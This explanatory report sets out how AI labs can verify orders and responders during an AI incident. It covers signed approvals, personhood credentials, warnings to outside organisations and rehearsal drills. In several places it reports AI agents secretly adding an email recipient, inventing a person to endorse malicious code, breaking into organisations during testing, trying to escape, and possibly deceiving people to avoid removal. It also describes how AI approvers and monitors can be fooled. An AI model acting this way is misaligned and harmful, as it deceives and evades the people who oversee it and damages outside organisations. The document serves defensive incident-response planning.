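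Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argues that neither authentication nor delegation is enough to show that a particular request is authorised. Suppose the head of security lets her assistant "handle incident messages". That permission is real, but it doesn't settle whether it covers reconnecting a model that tried to escape, and he would not know from it whether she wanted machine group 7 back online.

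Kodathala and colleagues require that an attacker who controls the agent can't produce an approval, and that the approval covers exactly the action the system then carries out. In their design, separate software that the agent can't reach shows a description of the action on the approver's phone. The approver signs that description, and the software carries out only the stored action.

The source of the description made a large difference in their tests. In one test, an agent asked to email a report to the user's boss secretly added another recipient. All 15 AI models acting as approvers agreed to the email when shown the agent's own account of it, but all 15 refused when shown a description generated from the email itself. Over a wider set of attacks, the independent description raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that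 resembled attacks. The researchers did not test human approvers, so the size of the benefit for people is unknown.

A lab should let agents deliver signed orders but never hold the keys that sign them. The assistant could deliver the head of security's order at 02:10, and the engineer would check her signature, the fields and the second approval without having to trust the assistant. An agent could also place a reversible hold, since that needs little proof, but only people could lift it.

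No settled standard exists yet for tying an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute, still listed the problem among its open questions. The draft received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

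An AI reviewer would be more useful with the power to veto an order than with a vote towards approving it. In Anthropic's study, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. But the same false description deceived 15 models from nine companies into approving the altered email. A quorum of AI approvers could therefore fail all at once, and one of them might be the model under investigation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

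## Would personhood credentials help, including with people outside the company?

A valid signature shows that someone or something used the head of security's key. If an AI agent has gained control of the device that holds the key, the engineer in the example call can't tell whether the agent or the head of security signed. Some researchers want to address this problem with personhood credentials, which are digital credentials showing that the holder is a real person without showing which person. These would add little between colleagues, who need to know exactly who they are dealing with. They would be more useful between strangers, although a company that gets a warning from an AI lab would still need other ways to check the warning.

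### How a personhood credential works

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed these credentials as a defence against fake accounts run by AI. They judged that AI in 2024 could not pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography, and the credentials rely on both limits. A government, non-profit or company could issue them, but it would need a way to tell people apart, such as identity documents, iris scans or vouching by people it already trusts.

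An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and the services and the issuer can't use the credential to link these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. The limit applies per issuer, so a service that accepts three issuers could have three accounts for one person. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to a single one, which would have too much power over who can take part online.

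Suppose the head of security gets a credential from a government office:

1. Her phone creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. She shows her passport. The office checks that it has not already issued a credential for that passport, and marks the number as used.
3. The office adds her public key to its list of valid keys, without recording which passport it belongs to.

Later she opens an account with an online service:

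1. Her phone calculates a number from her private key and the service's name. Cryptographers call this number a nullifier, and it acts as her pseudonym there.
2. The phone proves that it holds the private key for some public key on the office's list, and that it used that private key to calculate the nullifier.
3. The service checks the proof, confirms that the nullifier is new and opens the account.

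If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same nullifier and the service refuses. Another service would get a different nullifier, so the two services could not tell that both nullifiers came from her.

The phone's proof is a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard method for proving that someone holds a private key works even with tiny numbers. In this example, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. If her private key is 7, her public key is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

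1. Her phone picks a secret random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The service sends a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone calculates 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it sends the remainder after dividing 26 by 11, which is 4.
4. The service compares 2⁴ = 16 with 9 × 13³ = 19,773, which also leaves 16. The proof is valid.

The service can't work out the 7 from the reply because it doesn't have the 5. (With numbers this small it could try every key, so real keys are far longer.) Someone without the private key could prepare an answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. This proof reveals which public key is hers. A personhood credential needs a more elaborate proof, which shows that the phone has the private key for one of the public keys on the list without revealing which one.

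### The four questions again

At best, the credential answers question 1, whether the engineer is dealing with a person. By design, it doesn't answer question 2. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't confirm anyone's legal identity, so it wouldn't directly stop one person from posing as another. The people who defrauded Fideuram could all have held valid credentials. The credential also doesn't show what the head of security ordered or whether she had the authority to order it.

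The lab could record her pseudonym when she joins and check for it at 02:10. The credential would then identify her, but no better than an ordinary key she had registered with the lab in person.

Even the answer to question 1 depends on who controls the device. A thief with her unlocked phone may be able to use her credential, and some people would lend or rent out theirs. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services set no limits, with people passing the check and then handing the account to an AI. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to block bots. An AI agent that controls the phone might not need a human accomplice, because it could get a valid proof from the credential software itself.

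Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or to require regular checks that the original holder still has them. They also want holders to be able to cancel stolen credentials, but this conflicts with privacy. If the issuer never recorded which key is the head of security's, it won't know which one to cancel when she reports her phone missing. Backup codes could help, and so could short expiry dates, which would soon make a stolen credential useless.

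Their main defence of personhood credentials is that the credentials limit the scale of deception. A fraudster can still hand one verified dating profile to an AI, but will deceive fewer people than with many profiles, and the site can ban the credential once someone complains. This is a good argument for a dating site, where cutting a fraudster from 1,000 accounts to one would remove 99.9% of the fake profiles. It is a poor argument for an AI lab, because the impostor who calls the engineer needs to succeed only once, and a ban the next morning would not bring back stolen model weights.

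### A credential that names its holder

An employee credential states who its holder is and what job they do. For example, the lab signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to its head of security until a given expiry date. Her device then proves that it has the matching private key by signing a fresh challenge.

Companies can already buy something similar for meetings. Okta (2023), which sells identity-provider services, announced a feature that authenticates people in encrypted Zoom meetings by their email addresses. An intruder who controls the identity provider could probably get the same confirmation, so a lab should issue its responders' credentials from a separate system.

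| Question | Personhood credential | Employee credential |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person? | Yes, unless someone has stolen or rented it or an agent controls the device | Not certain, since an agent could use the key |
| Is it this person? | No answer | Yes, if she alone controls the key |
| Did she give this instruction? | No answer | Only if she also signs the order |
| May she give it? | No answer | Shows her role, but the lab must check that it is current and covers the order |

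Adler and colleagues note that people could present a personhood credential alongside other credentials. For a lab, the main benefit would be protection against invented staff. Scattered Spider has created new employee identities inside its victims' systems. If every staff account needed its own personhood credential from a single issuer, the group would need another real person's credential for each fictitious colleague. The lab could also check that two approvals came from two people rather than one person with two accounts.

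That gain is small for employees who have shown their passports in person, but larger for contractors whom nobody at the lab has met. The two credentials should be on separate devices, or someone who steals one device could use both.

### World ID on Zoom

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how it works. A spherical device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. A signed copy of the face image stays on their phone. Since 18 October 2026, Zoom's business customers have been able to use World ID in meetings. Software compares the Orb image with a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the person's video.

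It is easy to overstate what the badge proves. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that it signals that people are human and are who they claim to be. Zoom (2026) made a narrower claim in April, calling the feature a check of "human presence". The face match goes further than a bare personhood credential because it ties the face on the screen to a person who stood in front of an Orb. That should make a fake like the one at Arup harder to carry out. But a face match doesn't establish a name or a job. Unless the company links each World ID to a staff record, a stranger with a genuine World ID might join under the head of security's name and still get the badge.

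According to Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings*, World's parent company, Tools for Humanity, has announced an integration with Okta. This might close the gap by supplying the name.

The badge also stays active on a Zoom account after the check, for 24 hours by default and for up to 30 days if the employer extends it, according to Torpey. If the head of security passes at 17:00, her account could still show the badge at 02:10, when someone else may be using it. ITPro's *Zoom launches new verification features to tackle AI impersonation* reports that participants can be required to pass the check before entering a meeting and can also face one during a call. A lab that uses the badge should therefore ask for a new check before acting on any order to restore access. Neither the badge nor a new check helps the engineer in the example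 call, because he is on the telephone.

Regulators have objected to how World collects its data. Torpey lists several rulings:

- In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there, because it had obtained consent by offering its own cryptocurrency.
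- In October 2025, the Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds.

World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, replies that users do not have to give the company their photos and that anyone can inspect the code. The system also avoids a central database of individuals, according to Nusca.

An employer would not need to offer cryptocurrency, so the Kenyan and Philippine objections apply less directly to a workplace. But an employee who needs the badge to do her job isn't entirely free to refuse the scan. Hong Kong's objection is harder for a lab to answer, because a lab can authenticate its staff without scanning their eyes.

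The first customers are weak evidence that the product works. Two of the five design partners World named, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's crypto arm, had bought its cryptocurrency. Adler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that such tokens could complicate the financial relationship between issuers and holders. Three of those researchers worked at OpenAI, and a Tools for Humanity employee contributed ideas. The researchers disclosed the connection and endorsed no particular system.

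### Agents, reviewers and anonymous tips

A personhood credential could also show that a real person stands behind an AI agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for their agents, and that a service could suspend this right if an agent caused harm. World included tools for verifying agents in an upgrade this April, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). But when the head of security's AI assistant calls the engineer, he needs to know that it works for her, not just that it works for somebody. Adler and colleagues accept that such cases will probably need a fuller system.

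Personhood credentials are more promising where people have no reason to know one another. The AISI agent invented an engineer to endorse its malicious code on GitHub. If GitHub had marked accounts that held a credential, and allowed only one account per credential, the invented engineer would have lacked the mark unless the agent had obtained a credential from a real person. The student who challenged the code would then have had a good reason to discount the endorsement.

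A lab could use the same rule for tips from the public. Someone who sees a model attacking a website could report it under a pseudonym, and the lab would still know whether five reports came from five people or from one person with five accounts. The credential would also help people who rely on a synthetic voice, like the man in an example by Adler and colleagues whom companies' phone systems keep flagging as a bot.

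### Warning a stranger about a model's intrusion

In 2026, AI developers and testers had to tell organisations they had no dealings with that a model had reached their systems. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on Thursday 23 July, had found all three intrusions by the next day, and began notifying the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the earliest activity dated from April and that Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it went public on Thursday 30 July. After its own incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notified affected users and businesses, according to Information Security Buzz.

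A recipient has good reason to doubt a stranger who writes that an AI has broken into their systems unnoticed and that they should reply urgently, because a fraudster would write the same thing. Anthropic did not name the three organisations and said publicly that it had yet to reach one of them, so for a while an impostor could have told almost any company that it was the one Anthropic had not reached.

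The recipient has to establish both that the lab sent the warning and that the warning is true. If the message gives the time of the intrusion, the account involved and the network address it came from, the recipient can check its own logs for them. But whoever broke in also knows these details, so a match confirms the intrusion without showing that the lab sent the warning.

The recipient can start responding before it knows who sent the message. Its own staff can read the logs, preserve evidence and replace weak passwords, which were among the weaknesses Anthropic's models exploited. They should not install software, open remote access, hand over logs or pay anyone until they have authenticated the lab. A lab can make this easier by never asking for any of those things in its first message. If labs make this a public rule, a message that breaks it will immediately look suspicious.

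#### Published security contacts

Many organisations publish a contact for security reports, often in a file called security.txt at a standard place on their website. The format requires a contact and an expiry date, so that people can tell when the details are out of date. A lab could use such contacts in both directions:

1. The lab writes to the recipient's published contact. It gives a case number and enough detail to search the logs, and asks only for a call back.
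2. The recipient finds the lab's security number by typing the lab's web address by hand, ignoring any link or number in the message.
3. The recipient calls and gives the case number. The lab confirms that it sent the warning.
4. The lab authenticates the recipient before it explains how the model got in.

Step 4 is easy to forget, but without it an impostor posing as the victim could collect instructions for breaking into the victim's systems. The lab might ask the recipient to show that it controls its website by posting a random code there. However, the model or another intruder may also control the site, or be reading the email account that receives the warning. In that case, it is safer to call a number listed in an official company register, even if the receptionist who answers has never heard of the lab.

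#### Contacts exchanged in advance

Before an incident, a lab can exchange contacts with other labs, its cloud providers and its regulators, though it can't predict which small company a model will attack. Ten organisations make 45 pairs, and one meeting can cover them all if each organisation gives the others two names, two out-of-hours phone numbers and a public key. The key lets the recipient check that a later warning comes from the lab. When a contact leaves, the organisation's other contact should introduce the replacement, because an impostor could also send an email claiming to be the successor.

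Even a genuine outsider may lack the authority to make a particular request. A cloud provider can disconnect a lab's machines, so its contract with the lab should name the lab staff who may request this. A regulator may have the legal power to demand records, but the on-call engineer should leave that judgment to the lab's lawyer, who can call the regulator on its published number.

#### Introduction by a national cyber agency

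If two organisations cannot verify each other, a national cyber agency that both can verify may introduce them. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident. Such an agency could call an affected company, confirm that the warning came from the lab and pass on the lab's phone number. The agency would be vouching only for the sender, so the company would still have to confirm the intrusion in its own logs.

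Criminals also pose as agencies. In June 2024, CISA warned that telephone scammers were impersonating its staff and advised people to hang up and call its published number. A company should do the same when a caller claims to be from an agency. An agency may have no contact at a small firm, or no standing in the firm's country, in which case its counterpart there would have to make the introduction.

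Agencies may struggle with the number of cases. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many may not involve anyone outside the labs. But if even 1% of 20,000 incidents did, labs would have to make 200 warning calls, each to someone with reason to suspect a scam. It makes sense to use agencies only for organisations that don't respond through their published contacts, and for cases where the model, or someone using the same way in, may still have access.

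## What should an AI lab rehearse?

An engineer who has only read about callbacks, challenges and signed orders will probably make mistakes using them in the middle of the night, and the colleague he is trying to reach may too. A rehearsal would reveal these mistakes before a real incident. Governments and think tanks have run AI crisis exercises since 2024, but the published accounts do not describe anyone posing as a responder.

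### What past exercises tested

Most of these were tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to act on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. They struggled to verify the intelligence, but the account does not mention anyone doubting the colleagues who supplied it. One attendee said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

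IST ran another exercise on the same theme that June. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) concluded from the two exercises that people poorly understand what a loss of control would involve. IST later added that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models can do. Neither account mentions anyone impersonating a responder.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise closest to this problem, though its scenario did not include impersonation of responders. In four two-hour sessions, players advised the US president after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. All four groups wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks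 they would use to do so, and it asked for trusted communications. The other three groups, some of which included former senior officials, did not raise the problem, so a lab shouldn't expect its engineers to think of it unprompted.

RAND Europe and its partners later tested senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with a simulated crisis in which criminals exploited a government-backed model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants without agreed thresholds spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The paper's summary does not mention impersonation either.

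Public accounts of two American exercises don't show whether participants rehearsed authenticating one another. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 experts for four hours to practise responding to an attack on an AI-enabled system, SecurityWeek reported. CISA did not disclose the details of the incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), so outsiders can't tell whether it involved someone impersonating a colleague. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a session for public safety agencies on how AI could undermine the public's trust in first responders.

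Participants in RAND's exercises played ministers or the president's advisers, and those in IST's April exercise played government bodies. An engineer with the technical access to reconnect the machines needs a different rehearsal from a minister, who needs to practise deciding whether a crisis has begun.

### What frameworks and laws require

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set escalation protocols and test them in regular exercises. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also favours written playbooks, tested escalation procedures and relationships formed in advance, but does not discuss how responders can tell who is calling.

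Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) compares what several developers have disclosed about incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. Neither company described how responders verify one another, but they may still have such a procedure, since the institute did not ask about this specifically and a lab has good reason to keep parts of it private.

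The reporting rules mostly concern what a company tells the authorities after an incident. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and keep the records for at least five years. The summary lists a timeline, a chain of events and a root cause among the things a report must include, but nothing about authenticating responders. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents but lets them choose the method.

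A lab could meet these deadlines and still obey an impostor in the first ten minutes. But because the lab must reconstruct events, it has another reason to log who gave each order and how the engineer checked it.

### Does training work?

The best evidence comes from phishing training, and it is discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months. The hospital system sent ten different simulated phishing emails and randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to none. Clicking a link showed a lesson to employees in the training groups and an error page to those in the untrained group.

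Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The choice of phishing email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others fooled 30%. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no clear difference. Staff ended more than half of the training sessions within ten seconds and completed fewer than a quarter. People who finished interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they may already have been more careful.

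An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that training people after they failed a test did not help and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller study from the same group, found that such training could cause overconfidence. Ho and colleagues think this study also suggests that most of the benefit comes from reminding people of the threat, because a warning email worked as well as the training.

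Lain and colleagues' more useful finding for a lab is that employees who could report suspicious emails quickly exposed new phishing campaigns and kept reporting over long periods. They could expose a campaign without everyone spotting the fake, as long as someone did and knew what to do next.

A smaller experiment also suggests that a habit of pausing can help. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 study of 355 university students and staff, in which those given mindfulness training were less susceptible to a phishing email ten days later than those given additional rules or no training.

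None of these studies tested phone callbacks or cryptographic challenges, so the case for rehearsing them is partly an inference. Phishing lessons mostly teach people to notice something wrong, but a verification procedure requires a check for certain kinds of request, however convincing the voice. Everyone also practises in a rehearsal, whereas in the hospital study only the people who clicked, typically about 10% of recipients, received a lesson.

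Responders have to practise often. Ho and colleagues cite research in which the gains from security training disappeared after four or five months, and one study in which they lasted only a month. A callback and a challenge take about four minutes, so each responder could practise them monthly. The full drills below could run once or twice a year.

### Four drills

These drills use spare machines with no model on them and no internet access, so a mistake does no damage. A controller runs each drill, knows which requests are forged and can stop the drill at any time. The time limits are proposals for a team of about 20.

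#### Drill 1: the example call

The on-call engineer plays himself. A member of the security team plays the caller, using a clone of the head of security's voice, which the head of security has agreed to. The head of security is also the incident commander for this drill, so she may order a reconnection if a second approver consents. She, her deputy and the approver are on standby.

1. The controller secretly draws one of four versions: a valid order, an impostor's order, a real order that someone has altered in chat, or a real order from the head of security after she has left the incident.
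2. The engineer receives the chat message and the call, with 20 minutes until the supposed deadline.
3. He hangs up and calls back on a number from his printed card. In some runs she does not answer, and he has to try her deputy.
4. He verifies whoever answers, checks the signed order and contacts the second approver.
5. The controller ends the drill at the deadline and asks the engineer to explain his decision.

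To pass, the engineer must carry out the order before the deadline and do nothing beyond it if he receives the valid one, or refuse if he receives any of the others. If he suspects a forgery, he must also warn the team within ten minutes, because the caller may try to fool someone else. An engineer who refuses only because the voice sounded odd fails, since the next clone may sound more convincing.

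#### Drill 2: a crisis meeting with an uninvited participant

In one exercise, an incident commander and ten responders hold a video call, along with a doorkeeper whose only job is to check who is present. A member of the security team joins under the name of a real contractor who is not working on the incident. A real outside lawyer, whom few of the responders know, joins late. A meeting transcriber also joins automatically through someone's calendar.

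1. The doorkeeper compares the participants with the incident roster and removes the transcriber.
2. Five minutes in, the false contractor joins with the camera off and blames a bad connection.
3. Three minutes later, the lawyer joins with the same excuse.
4. Each time, the doorkeeper stops the discussion, moves the newcomer to a waiting room and calls that person on a number the lab already has.
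5. If the impostor has heard anything useful, the commander moves the team to the channel it set up beforehand.

The team passes if it stops talking within a minute of each unexpected arrival, keeps the impostor out and admits the lawyer within ten minutes. The drill includes the lawyer because otherwise a doorkeeper could get a perfect score by refusing everyone.

#### Drill 3: a night with the login service off

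Twenty responders take part, including the five people who can approve the most serious orders, along with two help-desk workers. The identity provider stays on, but participants agree not to use anything they reach through the company login.

1. At 21:00 the incident commander summons the team using only the printed card.
2. Everyone reports on the spare channel and answers one challenge.
3. The commander asks for a hold, then for an order that needs three of the five approvers.
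4. Two callers ask the help desk to register a new security key. One is a locked-out engineer and the other is an impostor who knows a different engineer's personal details.
5. The next day, the team corrects every wrong number and replaces every dead battery.

The team passes if someone responds for each role and three approvers reach a decision within 15 minutes. The help desk passes if it registers a key only for the real engineer, after seeing him in person or having a verified colleague vouch for him.

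SANS suggests a harder version, drawing on a debrief from a company that AI agents attacked in July 2026. It asks whether a team has rehearsed two severe incidents in the same week, and whether anyone would be paged within an hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. During the July attack, alerts fired over a weekend at the wrong severity and reached nobody on call. SANS sells courses on these skills, but a lab can answer both questions without them.

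#### Drill 4: an executive who has lost every device

One of the five approvers calls from a hotel phone. A thief has taken her bag, with her phone, laptop and security key, and she wants to join the response.

1. The duty officer notes any information she offers but treats her as unverified.
2. He gives her role to her named alternate and suspends the keys on her missing devices.
3. He chooses a colleague who can meet her and vouch for her, or asks her to come to the office.
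4. Once someone has verified her in person, she collects a sealed spare device, and the team replaces her old keys.

In some runs the caller is an impostor, and the duty officer does not know which runs these are. He passes if the alternate takes over within ten minutes and the caller gets no access or authority before verification. If the executive is genuine and near an office, she should be back working on the incident within two hours. She fails the drill if she uses her rank to hurry the duty officer.

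The table separates established advice from advice inferred for an AI lab. Most of the established advice comes from the security guidance and practitioners in earlier sections.

| Drill | Published practice | Inferred for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Example call | Calling back on a known number; testing whether pages reach staff at night | Mixing valid, forged, altered and unauthorised orders |
| Uninvited participant | Verifying everyone on a response call | The doorkeeper's role; removing AI tools; including a genuine stranger |
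| Login service off | Out-of-band channels; taking away email and chat in a rehearsal | The false help-desk call during the outage; testing the approvers at the same time |
| Lost devices | Checking identity in person before a risky reset | Handing over to an alternate; scoring the executive |

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a lab needs to know:

- *Time to verify* runs from the request's arrival to the responder's decision. The lab should report the slowest time as well as the median, and count unfinished checks separately, because leaving them out makes the team look faster.
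- *False acceptance rate* is the number of invalid requests that responders obeyed, divided by the number of invalid requests they received.
- *False refusal rate* is the number of valid requests that responders refused or did not settle in time, divided by the number of valid requests.
- *Share reachable* is the proportion of people on the roster who answer on the spare channel and pass a challenge within a set time, such as 15 minutes.

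Valid requests should make up a good part of any drill. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents up to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That analysis predates today's agents and covers failures such as discrimination, which seldom lead to urgent phone calls. Still, it suggests that many real incidents will involve only genuine colleagues, and that refusing them will be the more likely mistake.

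The share of people reached in a drill also shows whether an approval rule is practical. The earlier quorum calculations assumed that each approver had an 80% chance of answering at night, which gave a rule of any three of five a 94% chance of success. If only 60% answer in the drill, that chance falls to 68%, and the lab needs more alternates or a better way to wake people.

#### What small numbers show

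Suppose that responders face 30 forged requests and refuse them all. If the true false acceptance rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰

If none of 30 forged requests succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a perfect record would occur about 5% of the time. If one of the 30 requests succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 15%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the upper limit. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

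The trials are independent only if one result does not affect another. If three teams of ten each make a joint decision, the lab has three trials, not 30, and a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of 63%. Staff also warn one another about tests. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, split participants into 30 random groups partly to make this less likely. A lab could spread its test calls over several weeks and vary the story.

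Comparisons between drills are even less certain. If three of 15 engineers obey an impostor in March and one of 15 does in September, training may have helped. But if training had no effect and there were four failures in total, chance would still produce a drop at least this large about 30% of the time. A small lab will learn more by finding out why each failure happened, for example because a phone number was out of date or nobody understood a rule.

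### Objections to drills

Deceptive drills can damage trust between colleagues. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees liked phishing simulations, but also studies that found stress and fatigue from too many warnings. Much of the deception is unnecessary, because staff can know that a drill week is coming and that some requests will be forged, without knowing which. The lab should avoid cruel stories such as a family emergency, explain the result the same day and never use failures in performance reviews. It should also delete any cloned voice used in the drill. People will be more alert than usual during an announced drill, so the measured failure rate will probably be lower than the real one.

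Drills also give impostors a good way to make an engineer relax, by claiming that "this is only a drill." Responders should follow the same procedure during a drill week as at any other time. Only the controller can confirm that something is a drill, and only on the number printed on the card.

The person playing the impostor should read the whole procedure before the drill, because publishing it could help real attackers. An attacker who knows that the engineer will call back, for example, can arrange a SIM swap beforehand. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Similarly, the lab can publish its rule on calling back while keeping its keys, phone numbers, spare channel and duress phrases private. If the impostor can defeat the procedure just by knowing its steps, keeping the document secret would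 have given little protection.

An AI model inside the lab may read the authentication plan or guess most of it from published advice. The lab should keep the private details on paper and on devices its models can't reach, and assume that a model knows the rest. Keeping those details out of reach could make staff a more attractive target. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes RAND research on security designs that would force even a superintelligent system to rely on risky methods such as persuading people. He also warns that a contained system might use deception or persuasion to avoid removal. Staff should therefore practice verifying orders to loosen containment more than any other kind.

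A lab might also have a model play the impostor, since it could produce many varied calls cheaply. The lab should not use the model under investigation, and it should keep the transcripts out of training data so that later models don't learn which stories worked.

### The first ten minutes

This procedure fits on one printed page, with the phone numbers on the back. It applies to any instruction that arrives by chat, phone or video during an AI incident, and its timings are targets.

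**Minute 0: What does the request do?**

- If it pauses a run or disconnects machines while preserving all data and logs, do it now. Then verify.
- If it restores access, moves or deletes anything, turns off monitoring, resets a login or admits a new person, do not act yet.
- If it says that everything is fine, keep investigating and verify it like an order.

In the first minute, the employee ends the contact by saying, "I have to call you back. The rule is the same for everyone." The employee does not use any number, link or meeting the caller offers.

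In minutes 2–4, the person who received the order calls back using the number on the card and asks, "What do you want me to do?" without reading out the order first. If nobody answers, they call the deputy immediately.

**At minute 5, the responder sends a challenge** and selects the exact action requested as its purpose. If the reply is wrong, or the person has no device, the responder treats the person as unverified. If the responder hears the duress phrase, they change nothing and call building security from another phone.

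In minutes 6–7 of the drill, participants read the signed order's action, target, issuer, time, expiry and serial number. They also check that the issuer currently has authority over this incident.

**Minutes 8–9: Contact the other approvers yourself.** Ask what evidence they have apart from the issuer's account. If anyone refuses, stop.

**Minute 10: Decide and record.**

- If every check has passed, do exactly what the order states.
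- If any check has failed or is unfinished, leave the machines disconnected and keep monitoring on. Tell the incident commander on the spare channel, and page the next person on the list.
- Write down the time, the order, the number you called, who answered and what you did.
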